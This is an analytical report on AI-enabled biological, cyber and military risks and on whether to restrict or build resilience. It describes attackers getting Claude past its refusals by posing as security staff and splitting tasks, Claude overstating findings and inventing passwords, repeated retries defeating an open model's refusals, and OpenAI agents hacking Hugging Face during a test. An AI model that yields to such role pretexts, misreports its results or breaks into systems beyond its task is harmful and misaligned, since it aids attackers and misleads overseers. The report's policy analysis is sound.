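Outsiders cannot check much of what developers claim. Anthropic's September report omits the countries, the institutions and most of the scientific details, so nobody else can confirm the company's interpretation of the five cases it describes. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of a dangerous ability could help an attacker.

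An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it finds that the verdict relies heavily on expert opinion, possibly from fewer than ten people. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have made the model look weaker than it is. They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it gave outsiders early access to test for other dangers.

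Such an assessment is possible even when the evidence is confidential, because a trusted evaluator can examine it and publish only the conclusions. SecureBio, an independent organisation, has tested several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests, so that readers can at least judge how thorough the tests were.

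Even a good test of a model may miss part of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining AI agents with specialised biological software may create abilities that testers would not find by examining each separately.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used one of its models to search those exchanges, and its staff read the most suspicious ones that weren't part of deliberate safety tests and found no clear misuse. The public knows about this only because Anthropic disclosed it, and the company said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it hadn't found.

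### Defences that don't depend on the AI

Other defences work whether an attacker got his plan from a chatbot or a textbook. Anthropic (2026) wants governments to invest in these defences as well as regulate AI developers.

Screening of DNA orders acts at the materials stage. Researchers can buy made-to-order DNA by post, and many suppliers check who the customer is and compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences. Much of this screening has been voluntary, and standards differ between suppliers and countries. The lists may also miss new dangerous sequences, which matters more as AI gets better at biological design. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would close some of these gaps, and would burden science much less than blocking most biology questions.

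Disease surveillance can shorten the time before anyone notices an attack, though it can't prevent one. Hospitals report unusual illnesses, and some cities test their sewage for signs of infection. Coverage is patchy, particularly in poor countries, and a system that looks only for familiar diseases may be slow to recognise an unfamiliar one.

Vaccines take longer still. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days. Even that would be slow against a disease whose cases doubled every week, because if unchecked, they would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. Factories would then need more time to make enough doses. Until enough were available, people would depend on protective equipment, clean indoor air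 and keeping their distance from one another, all of which can work before anyone has identified the disease.

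## AI in cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent can do much of the work itself as well as give advice. A biological attacker, by contrast, needs hands-on laboratory skill, which AI has so far done little to give beginners.

### The stages of an attack

Most attacks on an organisation's network follow a similar course. The attacker picks a target, finds out what systems it runs, looks for a weakness and uses it to get in. The attacker then collects passwords and moves from machine to machine until reaching something worth stealing or breaking. AI models can now take part in every stage after the choice of target. The most detailed public account of this is of an operation that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025.

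Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but the attackers got round this by posing as employees of a security firm and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

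| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave the order to start |
| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses and tested them | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved their use on sensitive systems |
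| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up the whole operation | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

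Some security specialists doubted the account when it came out. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that would let other investigators confirm it. Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models. But Anthropic also had to admit that its own product had helped spies get into government agencies, which a company is unlikely to make up.

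The 80–90% figure is more doubtful than the attack itself. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and number of requests, so it measures the amount of work Claude did, not its importance. People chose the targets, built the software that coordinated Claude and made the main decisions. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same well-funded group would have broken into without AI.

### Simulated attacks

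Tests can show more clearly what a model does without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

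By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and did so in three of ten attempts.

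AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures task length much as METR does, but for hacking and at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

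AISI doesn't know whether those two models belong to a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't measure the limit of the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum, in *The AI Security Landscape*, thinks the latest models fit long-term trends and aren't a sudden jump. As an example, it cites an accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering test, which is only indirect evidence about hacking.

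### Networks with better defences

The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is looking for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, each step might attract attention. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then stopped the attack, even a model that made no mistakes would finish only about 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 72% of the time.

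AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

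Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two successful models devised new techniques and built some of their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier simulations.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Zero Energy had automatic protection but still no security team, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. However, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped review the network's design, thinks many live networks may be less secure. He also warned that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according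 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The limited evidence on evasion supports his caution. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, the model's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evasion was 52%, up from 51%.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

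On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had put any model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

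Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical", the next level up, also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. That requirement makes sense given that other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI decided to release Astra, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

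OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first condition. In tests by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings could be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the tests may have used different systems. AISI's later result on Zero Energy gives some independent support for the second condition, but the models had a head start, which weakens that support.

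The rating describes what Astra can do, but ordinary users can't necessarily get it to do those things. When OpenAI tested ways of tricking models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12.

### How an intrusion becomes physical harm

Hackers can harm people by cutting off information they depend on or by taking over machines, and they have done both without needing modern AI. A hospital that loses access to its records may have to postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. In 2017 the WannaCry attack led the health service in England to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Power and water companies use computers to control switches, pumps and valves, so an intruder who reaches those computers could cut off the supply or damage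 equipment. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.

On 11 and 12 October 2026, hackers got into the cooling systems of more than 500 French supermarkets and heated some units to 50°C, according to Chandrashekar's *Europe Supermarket Fridge Cyberattack*. One chain's chief executive put the cost at tens of millions of euros in a single day. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that a second wave hit at least eight countries in early November. Experts blamed outdated software and weak or default passwords, and there was no evidence that the attackers used AI, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

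AI could make cyberattacks worse by letting the same number of hackers reach more places at once. In Athens, a technician needed two hours to regain control of one butcher's refrigeration unit. At that rate, restoring 500 shops would take 1,000 hours, or more than 12 working days for ten technicians. Hospitals would also have to wait for technicians if an attack hit hundreds of them at once.

To kill millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off power or water across a large country for weeks, with engineers unable to restore supply by hand. No known attack has come close. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Such an attack, which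 would lock an organisation's files until it paid, would be serious, but the centre is not forecasting mass deaths.

### The damage documented in 2026

The best-documented thefts involve ARTEX, a free program that connects an AI model to hacking tools. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against targets including banks, governments, energy companies and health care. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

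Sources disagree about the scale of another ARTEX case, an attack on customers of a backup service. The Vanguard USA reports that the hackers gained access to more than 2,250 further client accounts, while The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes only attempted sign-ins to those accounts.

The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, drew more attention. The department detected it on 26 November and took several services offline as a precaution. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that it was "an AI-enabled attack", but his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. According to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), nobody has explained what the AI did or how the attackers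 got in.

The online platform for universal credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, came back six days after an AI-enabled cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), while pension services stayed offline, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The department said it was making regular payments as normal. Some claimants reported late or missing money, and 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The department had found no evidence of data loss.

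Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reports no evidence that ARTEX caused the outages that hit Microsoft, American air traffic and several banks in the days around the FBI's warning.

Little of the damage from AI-assisted attacks is well documented. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total cost for 2026, and none of these cases has a confirmed death. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Those figures don't show how many attackers used AI.

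The agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which shut down services or gave intruders a foothold. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency's view that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, with tools that made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper but gave them no abilities ordinary hackers lacked.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

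Cheap attacks can be profitable even when nearly all of them fail. Suppose each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Attacking 1,000 organisations once each would cost $168,000, or $16,800 per success if only 1% of the attempts worked. One large ransom could pay for the whole campaign. Attackers can't normally use that model without its safeguards, but the FBI found that most ARTEX users relied on cheaper Chinese models.

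Defenders can use AI too. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Defenders have some advantages because they can examine their own code and systems openly, before an attacker has seen them. If both sides use similar models, they should tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first leaves fewer for the attacker to exploit.

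After a flaw is found, defenders still have to install the repair. If 1,000 companies use a faulty program and half of them install the repair within a week, the other 500 are still exposed, and attackers may find the flaw by studying the repair. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. That is hard for a hospital that must test each update on equipment it can't switch off. Faster warnings would help. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) describes an FBI campaign that urges victims to report attacks quickly so that the bureau can alert others.

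A large software company may therefore benefit overall, since it can search its code for flaws before release and send fixes to customers automatically. Organisations with old equipment are more likely to be harmed. Danfoss, which made many of the hacked refrigeration controllers, said most were older products that no longer received updates, so finding their flaws faster wouldn't have fixed them. Haigh advises taking such systems offline. The Athens butcher did this by switching off the Wi-Fi to his refrigeration units, but a water company that monitors distant pumps over the internet would have to send people to check them.

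## How AI capability spreads, and whether to restrict it

Most of the hackers who used ARTEX relied on cheap Chinese models, so the safeguards on the leading American ones did little to stop them. Restricting a dangerous capability is worthwhile only if it delays other people's access for long enough to matter.

### How capability reaches more people

The most direct way to get a capable model is to download an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer then can't monitor how people use the model, ban users or add safeguards. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

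Falling prices also let more people use a capability. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. But V4-Pro didn't get as far as Opus, and repetition doesn't help if a model can't do one of the necessary steps at all.

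Developers can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, is relatively weak at exploiting software flaws. If the original model refused to answer questions about such attacks, the copy would have had little to learn from. Stealing a model's parameters would be worse, because the thief would have the original model immediately.

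Armies can get advanced AI by buying commercial models, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Cheap hardware widens access further. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). Weapons can use even cheaper hardware, such as the $50 to $100 guidance modules on Ukrainian drones.

### How far behind open models are

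Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated three months, so open models weren't steadily catching up. For hacking, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also tested GLM-5.2. The table shows which older closed models performed about as well as the open ones in the two governments' tests.

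| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

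The four-month average may be too low. Epoch AI also measures the gap as 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. But some private tests run open models through outside services that may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap. A range of four to eight months seems reasonable.

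The gap in hacking ability between open models and the leading closed ones may have widened since the spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests and found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. AISI had warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump. In a later joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models, and in October Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months.

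These results suggest that keeping a model closed can still delay the spread of its capabilities by some months. Uren (2026) therefore overstated the case in June by arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made restrictions on Mythos Preview pointless.

By these estimates, a dangerous capability that first appeared in a closed model in January could be available to download between May and September, and might run on a home computer by the following January. The spread could take longer if developers kept their models closed or removed the capability before release, or if governments restricted publication. The forecast also covers only what the software can do. Someone using an open-weight model that matched an expert's knowledge of biology would still need a laboratory.

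Defenders have less time than the lag suggests, because they first have to find out what the new closed model can do. The warning is useful only if companies test their models promptly and tell the people who run vulnerable systems what they find.

### The military use of commercial models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that governments have focused on whether AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and have overlooked how armies already use it for surveillance and target selection, where mistakes kill civilians now. For example, a 2023 American executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Almost no model had reached that threshold in 2024, so military uses of existing models largely escaped the reporting rules.

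The complaint still has some force. Journalists and UN investigators have examined the strike on Minab closely, but the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI concern abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. A model can help an army produce a thousand targets in a day without reaching any of those thresholds.

Khlaaf and her co-authors also fear that commercial models spread military intelligence, because companies train them on personal data. Someone can question a model about the people in that data, and attackers can sometimes extract parts of the data without access to the model's parameters, so keeping the parameters secret would not solve the problem. In 2024, somebody connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service and passed the web pages it found to a language model, which inferred strangers' names and jobs.

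That alarming example doesn't show that the model's training data was the problem. The face-recognition service found the people and the model only had to read the pages, so removing personal data from the model would have changed little. Khlaaf and her co-authors acknowledge that Lavender, the Israeli system, wasn't built on a commercial language model. The open web and companies that sell personal data may be more useful to a hostile army than the data a chatbot retains from training.

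Their argument about sabotage is more convincing. Commercial models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and an enemy could plant pages there that make a model misbehave in particular circumstances. The many people who rate a model's answers during training could cause similar misbehavior through their ratings. An army normally wants to trace every component of a weapon to its source, but it can't do that with a model trained on much of the internet.

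Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models. In 2026 the Pentagon instead used Claude, a commercial model, in Maven, and then replaced Anthropic with other commercial suppliers. Ukraine's drone makers come closer to separating the two, because they use small image-recognition models.

A military-only model wouldn't have saved the school in Minab, because it would have used the same outdated record. Khlaaf and her co-authors accept that such models would still make mistakes and might still leak data. An army that ran an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't depend on a supplier, but it still couldn't trace the model's training data.

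Separation would settle one part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, since a military that built its own model wouldn't face a company's refusals. But it would also remove a limit on military AI. Anthropic could object to autonomous weapons only because the Pentagon wanted to use its product. A government that chose separation would need its own rules to replace the supplier's.

### Restriction or resilience

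Nonproliferation limits who can get a capability, while resilience prepares society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm once the capability has spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, prefer resilience. The writer Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he worries more about weapons and hacking. He argues that AI is abnormal because its developers can't predict what new abilities will emerge, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell.

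Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Thompson hadn't said exactly what he wanted, so they were partly answering proposals they had supplied themselves.

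His point about unexpected abilities does not clearly favour either side. If nobody can predict an ability, that is a reason to test a model before releasing it, but also a reason to build general defences, because a rule aimed at known dangers may miss the new one.

Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly that restriction depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked as well as it has partly because enriched uranium is very hard to make. The methods for building AI are widely known, so a leak or a cheaper way of training could suddenly end the protection. To prevent that, governments might have to license models, ban open-weight releases and perhaps even restrict where researchers work. The United States once treated encryption software as a weapon and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online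 banking.

Advanced chips are a physical chokepoint for AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on them as a modest measure. But restricting chips mainly limits who can train a frontier model. It does much less to stop someone from running a model that a company has already trained and published.

Resilience spreads protection across several measures. Against fraudulent emails, for example, an organisation can filter its mail, block dangerous websites, limit what a stolen password gives access to and train its staff. If each measure independently stopped half the attacks that reached it, the four together would stop about 94%. If one failed completely, the other three would still stop about 88%, whereas a single restriction that stopped 94% would leave no protection if it failed. The advantage is smaller if the measures share a weakness, as four products from the same careless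 supplier might.

The weakest point of resilience is that it depends on so many people doing their part. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the American government is bad at this kind of work, and that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and audits. Showing that good resilience would be better than restriction isn't enough if governments won't pay for it, because a hospital without the staff to install updates will remain vulnerable.

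AI can also leave developers less time to get repairs to users before attackers exploit the flaws. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before the updated version reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the same systems could stop millions more attacks. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about defenders with AI specialists,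 such as Hugging Face, and Papadatos about most hospitals, which lack them.

The two camps disagree less about temporary restrictions than their general statements suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help temporarily, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly oppose relying on restriction as a permanent defence. In practice, the two camps disagree about how much liberty a government should give up for a delay of several months, and whether anyone would use the delay well.

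### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat AI as a matter of national survival. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists the strategy's three parts as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and deterrence to stop one country from racing ahead to superintelligence.

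The deterrent is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney sets out the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Great powers would fear for their survival if a rival built superintelligence alone, so they would stop the rival by hacking its data centres or even bombing them and their power supplies. A government that expected such attacks would have much less reason to race.

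The comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is easy to recognise. To stop a rival from building superintelligence, a country would have to attack before the rival had done any harm, based on a guess about what it was about to build. A data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one training an ordinary model. If the breakthrough came from better software on existing chips, there might be no new building to see.

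That uncertainty is the weakest point of the plan. A country that attacked too early might start a war over a product that posed it no threat, and one that waited too long would fail to stop the project. The threat of attack is also hard to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage would be relatively easy, and OpenAI's own models got into its research systems easily, which gives this view some support. But damaging one training run wouldn't destroy backup copies or the researchers' knowledge.

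Nonproliferation has a more practical weakness, because a government's firmest controls would fall on the companies it can reach. Most leading open-weight models come from China, so an American ban on publishing parameters would do little about them. The strategy also involves competition between countries, which gives each one reason to doubt the other's restraint.

The deterrent carries some risk of war. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control and cause extinction may accept that risk to delay it, but the delay would achieve almost nothing if that danger is remote. Even successful deterrence would only delay a dangerous system, and researchers would still have to make it safe.

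### Biology, hacking and drones

The same policy won't suit every weapon, because AI supplies a different part of each and defenders respond at different speeds.

| | Biology | Hacking | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads easily | Scientific advice | Tools that do most of the attack | Targeting software and cheap parts |
| What remains difficult | Materials and laboratory work | Evading well-defended networks | Launching very large numbers |
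| Where defence can keep up | Screening orders and detecting outbreaks early | Software that updates automatically | Places with interceptors and warning systems |
| Where it falls behind | Making enough vaccine | Hospitals and old equipment | Unprepared cities |
| What restricting AI models achieves | Possibly valuable time | Perhaps four to eight months | Very little |

Restricting models makes most sense in biology, because vaccines take so long that even a small reduction in the number of capable attackers might be worth having. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online. They underrate how much more a chatbot can do than a web page. But the trial with beginners found no clear benefit from the 2025 models, so physical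 controls are still very important. One practical test, recommended in their 2026 essay, is to have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report where the controls fail.

Restricting hacking models gains less time, but a few months' early access to a strong model could let a software company fix many flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Early access does almost nothing to protect old equipment such as the hacked refrigeration controllers, and helping the owners pay for replacements would be better.

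Drones don't need frontier models, and their cameras, motors and computers all have ordinary uses. Governments have a better chance of controlling explosives, watching for unusually large purchases and agreeing on which uses are illegal. Interceptors can protect an army or an airport, but protecting every city that well would be very expensive.

### Measures that help whether or not extinction is likely

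Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. The first strengthens society as a whole, including the free press. The second covers research, transparency from developers and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warnings, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI.

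People who fear extinction also have good reasons to support these measures. A misaligned AI trying to spread a disease would need someone to supply the materials, just as a terrorist would, so screening DNA orders could obstruct both. Fixing software flaws faster would leave an AI fewer ways into other computers. Protecting a model's parameters from theft should also appeal to both camps, since Narayanan and Kapoor count a leak among the shocks that society must prepare for. These measures would not reliably stop a system far better than people at evading them, but they might stop a weaker one or reveal the problem earlier.

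The camps disagree about the fourth group of policies, which includes open-weight releases and more competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor support these policies for now because they fear that a few companies or governments will control AI, but they admit that the policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. Someone who expects an AI takeover would worry that nobody could find and shut down every copy of a downloadable model.

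A possible compromise is to test the strongest open-weight models before publication and delay only those that show a serious new danger. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, even though a company can still add safeguards to a closed model after release. A three-month delay would do little harm if the tests found nothing, and it could give hospitals and software companies time to prepare if the tests found a danger. But the tests would cover most of the leading open models only if China took part, and Chinese companies would want assurance that American officials weren't using the tests to hold back competitors.
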